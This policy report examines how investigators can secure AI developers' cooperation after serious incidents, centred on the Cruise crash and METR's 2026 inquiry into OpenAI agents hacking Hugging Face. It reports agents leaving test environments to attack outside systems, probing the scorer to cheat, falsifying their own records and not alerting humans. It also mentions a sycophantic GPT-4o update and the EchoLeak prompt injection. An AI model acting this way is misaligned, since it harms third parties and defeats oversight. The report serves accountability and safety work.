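# Getting AI developers to cooperate in investigating serious incidents

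## What investigators need and why developers hold back

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes grave harm, or its developer loses control of it, investigators try to establish what the system did, why it did it and who is responsible. They depend on the developer, the company that built or trained the system, because it holds most of the evidence: the records of the system's actions, the system itself, the data used to train it, and the messages in which managers and engineers decided how to test and release it. But the developer has good reasons to withhold this evidence, since it may face fines, lawsuits or criminal charges over what the evidence contains. Investigators also need its help quickly, because logs expire and the faulty system, or its successor, may still be running.

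There is no generally accepted definition of an AI incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. That definition covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) adds near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. A *serious* incident is one in which an AI system caused grave harm or came close to it, or in which its developer lost control of it, though each reporting law sets its own threshold.

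In one such incident, on 2 October 2023, a human-driven vehicle in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The driverless car ran over her and stopped. Its detection system did not register that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over to the side of the road and dragged her more than 20 feet, according to the US Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. In another, during an internal test in July 2026, agents run by OpenAI (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes both Anthropic's and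 OpenAI's agents as having left test environments and entered outside companies' systems.

### Four kinds of evidence

Investigators first need logs and transcripts. A transcript records one agent's run, including its actions, the replies from its tools and, if the developer kept it, its written reasoning. Victims have logs too, but these show only the agents' outward actions. Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Early accounts gave the motive as theft of the test's solutions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, later examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR concluded that the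 agents seemed to be looking mainly for information on how the automated scorer worked, and less for the answers. Nobody could have learned this from the victim's logs. Written reasoning is still imperfect evidence because it does not always match the process that produced the action, as Ezell and colleagues caution.

A transcript records what a model did once. An investigator with access to the model can test what it would have done in different circumstances, which is often the only way to tell a mistake from deliberate disobedience. The remedy depends on which it was. If a model deleted monitoring code because it misread its task, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them may be enough. If it knew that its developer would object, it will probably find a way around the filter. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on such investigations, describes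 a test on the model Kimi K2 Thinking. The researchers gave it a small coding task that was blocked by many old errors, and in 13% of runs it forced its work through without fixing them, against instructions. They then varied the number of errors. The model cheated less often when there were fewer errors, which fits reluctance to do tedious work better than a misunderstanding. They also let the model choose a narrow review of its work that would hide the shortcut, and it did not choose that review more often after cheating. They settled on laziness as the explanation and found no substantial evidence of misalignment, but conceded that the model might have recognised that it was being tested.

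Such experiments need the same model version, the saved transcript and a snapshot of the files the agent was working on. Even with all three, an exact rerun may be impossible if the agent interacted with live outside services.

Training data and records show where a behaviour came from, and so whether other models are likely to share it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI said, in an explanation Ezell and colleagues quote, that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may together have caused the problem. Forming that hypothesis required a list of the changes, which GPT-4o's conversations could not have provided. The Decoder reported that when agents break out of tests, METR wants outside researchers to be able to search the training data for similar episodes, and ideally to retrain models with parts of the data removed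 to see whether the behaviour goes away. Such retraining is expensive, and only the developer has the materials.

Emails, meeting notes, test approvals and people's memories can help show what a company knew, when it knew it, and who chose to go ahead. These questions were central to the Cruise case. The day after the crash, Cruise gave the federal road-safety regulator a video showing the woman being dragged, but the written report it filed that same day left the dragging out. A further report, ten days after the accident, did not correct the omission. The car's data could establish how the woman came to be dragged, but it could hardly explain why the people writing the report failed to mention it. Similarly, IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by a policy institute, cites media reports that OpenAI had received warnings that its training approach could lead to this sort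 of incident. Investigators would need internal records and interviews to find out whether such a warning reached anyone with the authority to act on it.

### Three inquiries, often at once

The company's own inquiry usually starts first and has the best access. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company reconstructed its agents' activity itself and brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Such an inquiry can be thorough and honest, but the company decides which questions to ask and how much to publish.

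A safety investigation aims to find causes and prevent a repeat, and has no power to punish. The usual model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aircraft crashes and other transport accidents. Wei and Heim list its lack of regulatory authority as one reason companies take part in its investigations more readily. The board can still issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony. The United States has no equivalent for AI. METR's work at OpenAI had the purpose of a safety investigation but not the powers, and OpenAI set its scope. Fortune (2026) reported the policy analyst Peter Wildeford's comment that the public would be furious if an aeroplane manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. Common Dreams quoted two other critics, Arnold and Llerena, who also objected to the reliance on company consent and called for a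 federal body that could compel evidence and bring in experts such as METR.

Regulators or prosecutors run enforcement investigations, which can end in penalties or charges, and several can run at once. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August 2026. California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena too (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). By early November, Delaware's justice department had also opened an investigation (Baker 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*), a year after it approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure.

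These inquiries seek many of the same documents for different purposes. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) ordered OpenAI to identify every employee involved in the testing that led to the intrusion, and every employee who had ever raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. A safety investigator would want the same names, because those employees are the best witnesses. But engineers who learn that they are on a list compiled for an attorney general may become more guarded with every investigator.

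### The conflict of interest

A METR report published in May 2026 drew on information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to document 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Because developers train and deploy their agents in broadly similar ways, what one company learns from such a failure could help the others avoid it. But much of the benefit of disclosure goes to rivals and the public, while the company that discloses bears nearly all of the drawbacks.

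The Alabama subpoena shows how investigators can use a developer's own disclosures to demand more from it. State lawyers defined the incident partly by reference to OpenAI's blog post about it, and three of their sixteen requests cite or quote that post. Another request came from a press report based on unnamed sources, so OpenAI could not have kept everything private by staying silent. Bad publicity also comes early. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the Alabama Attorney General's Office news release that announced the demand for documents, already referred to the company's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". Developers also risk exposing trade secrets. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed METR to print only thirty verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning.

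Employees' interests differ from their employer's and sometimes conflict with them. A company can pay a fine and carry on, but an employee can lose a job or face charges, and the company may improve its own position by helping to bring about either outcome. When prosecutors settled with Cruise, they counted in its favour that the employees it had identified as responsible no longer worked there. Chief executives can also be sued personally. Florida sued both OpenAI and its head, Sam Altman, in a separate matter concerning the marketing of ChatGPT to children, according to ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*.

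The conflict also affects investigators, who are not fully independent if they need developers to invite them back. METR acknowledged that its staff had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this worry had influenced judgment calls in drafting and redacting its report, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. Withholding information is not always safer for a developer, however. Prosecutors charged Cruise over the false report, which left out part of what happened, and not over the crash itself.

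### Preserve, compel, reward, protect

Authorities have four tools for changing this calculation. The most urgent is the preservation notice, a formal demand that a company keep its records because an investigation or lawsuit is likely. Fifteen state attorneys general sent one to OpenAI in August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*. Authorities need to act quickly because companies may not keep records for long. Ezell and colleagues found, for example, that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default.

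Compulsion means ordering a developer to produce information by subpoena or under a reporting law. It works best for documents that the investigator already knows to ask for. In Cruise's settlement, prosecutors credited the company with pointing out issues likely to interest them and with sharing information they could not otherwise have obtained, which suggests what compulsion can miss.

Help of that kind is what rewards are for. *Cooperation credit* means a lighter outcome for a company that helps an investigation. In US criminal practice the outcome takes one of several forms:

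- A *declination* is a prosecutor's decision not to charge a company that could have been charged. It is no finding of innocence; as Mondaq explains the term, the case is one that prosecutors would have pursued but for the company's disclosure and cooperation.
- Under a *non-prosecution agreement* (NPA), the prosecutor agrees to file no charges if the company keeps certain terms.
- Under a *deferred prosecution agreement* (DPA), the prosecutor does file charges, and drops them later if the company keeps the terms. Cruise signed one. It accepted responsibility, paid $500,000 and took on three years of obligations, including a safety compliance programme and annual reports, with the charge held over it in case of breach.

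Since March 2026, a single Justice Department policy has governed most such decisions, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Under that policy, the department declines to prosecute companies that meet all its criteria and offers non-prosecution agreements to those that fall slightly short. All of this assumes there is a crime to charge, and an AI accident may not involve one.

The remaining tool, protection, limits who may see the evidence or what they may do with it. US aviation has a confidential reporting system that the space agency NASA runs on behalf of the aviation regulator. NASA has no authority over airlines and can guarantee anonymity, and Wei and Heim regard the system as the gold standard for voluntary reports. They also explain that it is hard for one agency to both protect and punish, because people will not volunteer reports to an agency that may fine them for what they say.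 Protection can also be negotiated. Cruise used a limited waiver of legal privilege to give prosecutors some documents that a company may ordinarily withhold because they concern confidential legal advice.

### What accountability would require

Investigators give something away with every reward or protection they offer, so there has to be a way to tell when they have given away too much. For this purpose, accountability has three parts.

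The consequences for the company must be serious enough that it would have paid to avoid them. The US Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors states the general principle that they should treat corporations neither more leniently nor more harshly for being artificial persons.

It must remain possible to dismiss, sue or prosecute the individuals responsible. The March 2026 policy applies only to companies, as A&O Shearman notes, and a bribery case shows how a company and the individuals involved can be treated differently. The US Department of Justice declined to prosecute the medical-device maker Balt, which had reported the misconduct and supplied information on the people involved, but those people still faced an indictment.

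The public must also learn the facts, including those that embarrass the company or the regulator. A settlement can satisfy one part of the test and fail another. Cruise's fine was small for a company running driverless cars on city streets. The employees Cruise held responsible had left, but the Department's announcement mentions no charges against them. Cruise did better at disclosing the facts, since it published the findings of its internal investigation and admitted the offence.

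## Voluntary access after the 2026 Hugging Face hack

Cruise shared its documents with prosecutors who could charge it. OpenAI, by contrast, let three outside researchers investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and they could not demand files or penalise a refusal. Their investigation is therefore a fair test of how much a developer will reveal when investigators depend on its consent, although OpenAI was under some pressure from the states' preservation notice and Alabama's subpoena.

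### From the attack to the disclosure

OpenAI had something of a warning before the hack. On 4 July, according to METR, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in an internal software repository, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI paused some evaluations, switched to a fresh copy of the repository and approved a restart on 7 July. It then launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. On 11 July hundreds of those agents attacked Hugging Face, which cut off their access on 13 July.

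Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. That announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar episodes, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

OpenAI came forward within a day of finding the source of the breach, which was already public. Its role might have been discovered anyway, because Hugging Face had rejected some of the agents as bots when their requests came from an OpenAI server. The case is therefore better evidence of how a company behaves once an incident is known than of whether it would report one nobody else had noticed.

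### The terms

OpenAI and METR agreed the scope on 29 July, and the researchers started work that evening. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, joined them under contract to METR. They had planned a single two-day visit but returned on 5–6 and 15–16 August, spending six days on site in all.

OpenAI set the examination period as 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the repository that day, and 13 July because that was the date of the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The transcripts and Hugging Face's account both supported the end date. Checking the start date was outside the terms, and almost everything the researchers read dated from 7 July or later.

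The agreement listed seven questions. Six resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was reasonable, because ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the way the task requires, and METR found that agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. It also suited OpenAI, since a yes would put part of the blame on the test.

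By the end, OpenAI had handed over about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning intact, and a record of more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. Nine OpenAI researchers talked to the visitors in some depth. The visitors could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset.

METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (fragments of words), far more than three people could read in six days, so METR had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. But copies of the same model made up about 5% of the attackers. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that it had lied in some of its analysis. An investigator free to take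 the transcripts away could have had another company's model repeat the work.

OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms of the engagement. OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. The researchers' private report to OpenAI quoted more than a hundred passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty into the published version. METR paraphrased some of the others and dropped at least one because it was too unsure of the meaning to paraphrase it. In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether the redactions had removed anything important that the text did not mention, and it stated that they had not.

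### What the terms left out

METR had published a list of what such an investigation should cover, and three items on it are missing from the agreement with OpenAI. The researchers did not examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how the behaviour had arisen in training and how to correct it.

The researchers could not have properly answered the second question even with permission to try. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, which the researchers could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This precaution is easy to defend after a model has attacked another company, but it ruled out experiments to distinguish a mistake from deliberate disobedience. METR could report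 the reasons the agents wrote down but could not test whether they were accurate.

The terms also excluded any assessment of how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had extended, or how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were. The researchers did not investigate whether the agents had used the same channels to attack anyone else. OpenAI said in a talk at the Black Hat security conference that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after 13 July. Both periods fell outside the agreed dates, so METR could not check these claims.

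The effect of these limits is clearest on the question of safeguards. According to The Decoder, METR thinks one thing a thorough investigation should establish is which safeguards were in force at the time. At OpenAI, the researchers learned that the company had deliberately switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's filters against cyber misuse for the test, as developers commonly do to measure a model's capabilities. METR thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but judging this was out of scope.

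The decision to restart on 7 July is a more serious omission. OpenAI had just found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal system. It investigated for about two days, then approved a new round of large-scale experiments that led to the attack. Anyone trying to assign responsibility would want to know who gave the approval, what they had been told and whether anybody objected. METR reported the pause and the restart, but none of its seven questions concerned a manager's decision. It described in detail what the agents did and left the company's decisions for others to examine. A safety investigator might accept that division of labour for a while, but it cannot satisfy the third part of the accountability test, which requires that the public learn the facts that embarrass the company.

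### What the researchers gained by asking again

The original plan would have produced a much poorer report. When the researchers arrived, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts it had selected and a partial reconstruction of the agents' messages. After they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and a full copy of the main message board, which arrived late on the last day. In a draft submitted on 1 August, the researchers warned that they could draw no confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data was and had had little time with most of it.

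OpenAI invited them back. On 3 August they sent a detailed request for the data they would need to be reasonably sure they had seen all the relevant activity. They made the request optional and offered to continue with the data they had, as long as the report described the gaps. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble the rest.

During the second visit, the researchers estimated the times of the agents' actions and searched every transcript they had for important behaviours. They also checked the transcripts against the message board and concluded that they were probably seeing only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and put the share at roughly 30%. It then changed course, inviting the researchers back on 12 August to examine a fuller set of transcripts and agreeing two days later to provide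 most of the information they had requested twice.

The third visit added to the findings and changed some of them. OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had, and selected them with a simple search that the researchers could understand and check. The researchers found that some agents had falsified small parts of their own records, which an earlier search for deception had missed. They could also put the agents' large joint projects in order for the first time. They learned that a recurring term in the messages, which had looked like the name of a phase in one of those projects, was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work. All the graphs in the published report, and most of the analysis, come from this last set of transcripts.

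OpenAI changed its mind about producing the data even though nobody could order it to. It may have wanted an accurate account, and METR praised its staff for making time in a busy period. But the researchers also had some leverage, because they were free to describe the limits of what they had seen. By 12 August OpenAI could expect them to report publicly that they had seen less than a third of the relevant activity, and it may have preferred to supply the rest. This leverage works only on a company that wants a credible report, and only if the investigator secures the right, before starting, to describe any gaps in the data.

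### Independence and the next invitation

The critics objected to OpenAI's control. Peter Wildeford used a comparison with an aeroplane crash to criticise its say over the scope, and Arnold and Llerena objected to its power to refuse.

The way the report was written gives them further grounds. OpenAI saw successive drafts between 1 and 24 August and returned redactions and comments. In response, METR made corrections and adjusted structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR did not see OpenAI's report before both were published on 26 August, although OpenAI had drawn on METR's work in writing it. METR admitted that it worried about future invitations, and explained that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that it wants to reduce the disincentives to sharing information about such incidents. This is a respectable motive, but it means that even an unpaid investigator has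 something to lose by offending the company.

METR said the exercise set "an excellent precedent". It stressed the openness of the staff it dealt with and the value of bringing in outsiders while the company's own inquiry is still under way. OpenAI defended the limits on mostly practical grounds. It said that the dates matched the first administrator access and the last meaningful attack, that a complete dataset would have taken longer to assemble, and that the redactions protected intellectual property.

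METR's findings are some evidence that it was candid. It reported that about 700 agents joined the attack, that they knew it was outside their task, and that ethical doubts very rarely stopped them. It found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. A company with complete control over the text would have been tempted to soften these findings. Wildeford's comparison is therefore stronger as a criticism of the limits on what METR could ask than as a reason to doubt what it reported. The comparison also assumes that there is a crash investigator, but the United States has no equivalent for AI. Without METR, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI's account and whatever Hugging Face could see from outside.

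Cotra, who was involved in the investigation, made a different criticism a month after the report, writing in a personal capacity. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that the enthusiasm for having outsiders "verify" and "audit" AI companies was premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make claims about risk precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. Cotra concluded that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. If that is right, the limit of thirty excerpts matters more than METR's statement about redactions implies. Readers may trust METR that nothing important is missing, but other researchers cannot reanalyse the reasoning and reach a different view.

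Lawmakers heard what METR had learned when its president, Chris Painter, testified about the incident to a U.S. Senate subcommittee on 30 September. He told senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about how AI systems had behaved (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

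OpenAI says all three mishandled sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several clear violations of its policies, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In a 9 October statement quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say which information was involved or what any of the three had done with it.

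The three gave different accounts of their firing. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access to it for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove that access when she no longer needed it and asked them to. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring, and said he had carefully removed sensitive details from material he shared. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

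On 8 October, the fired employees published a four-page joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*, a technology news site, and denied acting improperly in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much narrower access. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety monitors inside the company. OpenAI denied abandoning that commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

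Outsiders cannot settle this dispute from what the two sides have published. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot release without repeating the breach it alleges or exposing itself to a lawsuit. By either side's account, Wang's case seems to have had nothing to do with METR. Korbak's case is harder to set aside because he said METR was the reason he was given for his dismissal. OpenAI publicly rejected the three researchers' version in general terms but did not say specifically why it had dismissed him.

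Whichever side is right, the consequences for an investigator are bad. Access at OpenAI improved because the researchers kept asking and people inside the company kept finding them more data. Someone in Korbak's position has to decide many times a day whether an answer is allowed. If employees believe that a wrong guess could end with a security guard taking their badge, as Korbak says happened to him, they will answer only what they are asked. A subpoena does little to restore voluntary help. Written authority setting out what the contact person may share, agreed before the investigators arrive, would reduce the risk for the employee and for a company worried about real leaks.

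### METR and Anthropic

Anthropic's incidents are a useful comparison because the company searched for them itself. After OpenAI's disclosure, it reviewed roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. On 30 July it reported three cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. It then prepared to let METR examine the records, and on 9 September it announced a signed agreement.

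Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that its staff found a fourth incident while assembling transcripts for METR in August, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. The incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, more than three thousand times as many as before. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

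OpenAI also produced its fuller dataset because outsiders wanted to know how complete the first one was. Both companies had already examined their own records and believed they had the relevant ones. Neither seems to have been hiding anything at that point. A company that is working quickly and using AI systems to search is likely to stop when it has an explanation that fits, and the prospect of an outsider's questions gives it a reason to continue. An authority could get some of this benefit with little effort by requiring developers to assemble the evidence for an outside reader even when nobody has yet decided to investigate.

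It is less clear how METR's access to the incident records compares with the access it had at OpenAI. Two other METR reviews of Anthropic published that autumn, both on separate subjects, show how much the terms between the two organisations could vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review's publication or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but the possibility of a veto could still have influenced what they wrote.

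On 15 October, five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced a quite different arrangement, in which a METR team was receiving access similar to an employee's. The team's six members can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company cannot veto publication of their analysis, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions with the public. It also wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess. Anthropic was in early discussions about similar work with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

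The first test of a more open arrangement was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic shared a private version of its risk report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of 15 July was low. But it also published its disagreement with the company, concluding that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

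## Preserving and checking the evidence

METR developed its method as it went along, over three visits to a company that could refuse any request. Investigators who plan ahead can work in a better order, first stopping records from disappearing, then requesting specific ones, then deciding how much access they need to answer their questions, and finally testing whether anything is missing. Preservation has to come first because some of the evidence lasts only seconds and much of the rest only weeks.

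### Preserve first

The preservation notice that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen counterparts sent to OpenAI is a useful model, though it has gaps. The notice is addressed to Sam Altman and dated 3 August, three weeks after the attack ended. In it, they summarised the press reports, said that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and asked the company to preserve "all potentially relevant documents, data, and information".

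They then listed eleven categories. Several concern the attack: the intrusion, how OpenAI found out about it, the unreleased model, and the company's internal reviews and public statements. Others go further back, to earlier intrusions by OpenAI's models, other tests of the same kind, and notes that an agent had reportedly left for later versions of itself. The last three cover safety policies, complaints or recommendations about safeguards, and the staff who took part or knew. The states also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers from retaliation, which helps preserve evidence because some of what investigators need exists only in employees' memories.

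A company that expects litigation has a duty to keep the relevant records, even if it has received only a notice of this kind and not a court order. After receiving the letter, OpenAI could hardly argue that it did not expect a lawsuit. But the letter was addressed only to OpenAI. Hugging Face had its own server logs, and the agents had taken over a computing environment that another company rented from the cloud provider Modal. An investigator who wants those records has to write to their holders separately.

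Alabama closed some of the gaps with a follow-up subpoena three weeks later. The Alabama Attorney General's Office named six OpenAI entities and extended the demand to their staff, board members and affiliates. It ordered OpenAI to report any loss of records immediately and to state who destroyed each missing document, when, how and why. Whoever compiles the response must also supply an affidavit of compliance. These terms make it much harder to claim that nobody decided to delete a record.

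Investigators should collect the shortest-lived evidence first, a rule known in computer forensics as the "order of volatility". Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) adapted this rule for AI systems in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. Their version has nine layers.

| Order | Evidence | Chance of saving it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working memory of the AI chips | Almost none, unless the developer set up capture beforehand |
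| 2 | The full text given to the model, including instructions and retrieved documents | Lost with the request unless someone logged it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool requests in transit | Only if capture was running |
| 4 | Memory of the host computers and the agent software | Possible in principle, but the tools are immature |
| 5 | Logs of requests and responses | Usually good, if logging was on |
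| 6 | Document stores that the model searches | Good, but the contents keep changing |
| 7 | Saved records of an agent's actions and its stored memory | Good where the software keeps them |
| 8 | Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and saved training versions | Good for whoever holds them |
| 9 | Training data and the history of how the developer made the model | Best of all, but usually only the developer has it |

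By the time a notice arrives, the first four layers have usually gone unless the developer was already recording them. The practical work therefore starts with logs, where a few days can matter. Ezell and colleagues found that Anthropic keeps customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. If OpenAI had kept its internal logs for only that long, its records of the 4 July outage would have expired on the date of the states' letter. Its records of the first administrator access, which happened on 26 June, would have expired more than a week before the letter.

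A good notice would require the developer to switch off automatic deletion and take snapshots of the document stores, agent memory and settings, all of which change while the system runs. It would also require a hash of each file (a digital fingerprint that changes if the file does) and a log of every transfer. The fifteen attorneys general asked for "all materials" on each subject, which is very broad, but they specified none of these steps and left engineers to work out what to preserve.

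Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their workflow as a first scaffold and have not evaluated it across real investigations. They rank model weights among the most durable evidence, but OpenAI kept the main attacking model in an encrypted and deactivated form that no researcher could test. This suggests that a notice should also cover the decryption keys and the software needed to run the model.

### What destroying records can cost

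The heaviest penalty is up to 20 years in prison. Under the U.S. Code's *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy* (2011), it applies to anyone who knowingly destroys, alters or conceals a record to obstruct a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The provision also covers destruction in contemplation of such a matter, so a person can commit the offence before an investigation opens. A state inquiry alone would not trigger this law, but Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to the FBI.

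In federal lawsuits, courts can also penalise a company for losing electronic records. According to the article *Amended Rule 37(e)*, the rule on such losses applies when a party should have kept the records for expected litigation, did not take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order only what is needed to repair the harm. It may go further only if it finds that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information. According to Consilio's *When the Bough Breaks* (2024), the court may then tell the jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable, or decide the case against the party outright.

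A company therefore faces much lighter consequences for losing evidence carelessly than for destroying it intentionally, and a company with short retention periods can lose a lot of evidence carelessly. A detailed notice helps because, if the investigator has named a particular deletion setting and the company leaves it on, the company will struggle to call the loss an oversight.

OpenAI has been fighting over these questions in a copyright case since before the Hugging Face hack. In May 2025 a federal court ordered it to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. A judge refused to reconsider the order the following month, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). In July 2026 the publishers suing OpenAI (News Plaintiffs,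 2026) alleged that the company had deleted or compressed billions of conversations, making them unsearchable, and had kept deleting after the order. They asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million conversations it had produced, to treat the logs as proof of systematic copying, and to instruct the jury accordingly.

These are one side's allegations, but they illustrate how a company can keep a record and still make it useless. A notice can easily fail to cover this, so it should require the developer to keep records in a form that investigators can search.

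### Ask for records by the question they answer

Two published lists help an investigator decide what to request. The one by Ezell and colleagues matches each type of record to the possible causes it could reveal. The cause may lie in the system (how the developer trained and built it), in the context (the task, tools and information the agent had), or in a "cognitive error", when the agent fails to notice, understand, decide or act properly.

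METR's list of 28 July, which The Decoder summarised, begins with much the same questions about the agents' conduct that METR later answered at OpenAI. The questions that follow are about causes: whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause.

To answer these questions, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts or recreate the environments, interview staff and search the training data. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early investigations to establish basic facts. Both lists include transcripts and access to the model. Ezell and colleagues are more precise about settings and tools, while METR covers training and motive in more depth.

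Logs and transcripts show what happened and what information the agent had at the time. The request for them should cover every component of the system, including the filters and the code that passes text between the model and its tools, since the fault may lie there. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that let attackers extract confidential data with a malicious email. They could not tell from the public information whether the assistant had mistaken the email's hidden commands for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. The assistant's reasoning might show which of these happened, and logs of the email and the intermediate steps would show what the filters had let through.

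The investigator should also ask which tools the agent had, how it obtained any passwords or access keys, and what errors the tools returned. The investigator should ask for the time of each action too, which is easy to forget. The transcripts that OpenAI gave METR had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. The researchers had to estimate those from points where a transcript happened to show the real time, for example because an agent had run a clock command. OpenAI retrieved exact times for only 20 actions, which METR used to check the estimates.

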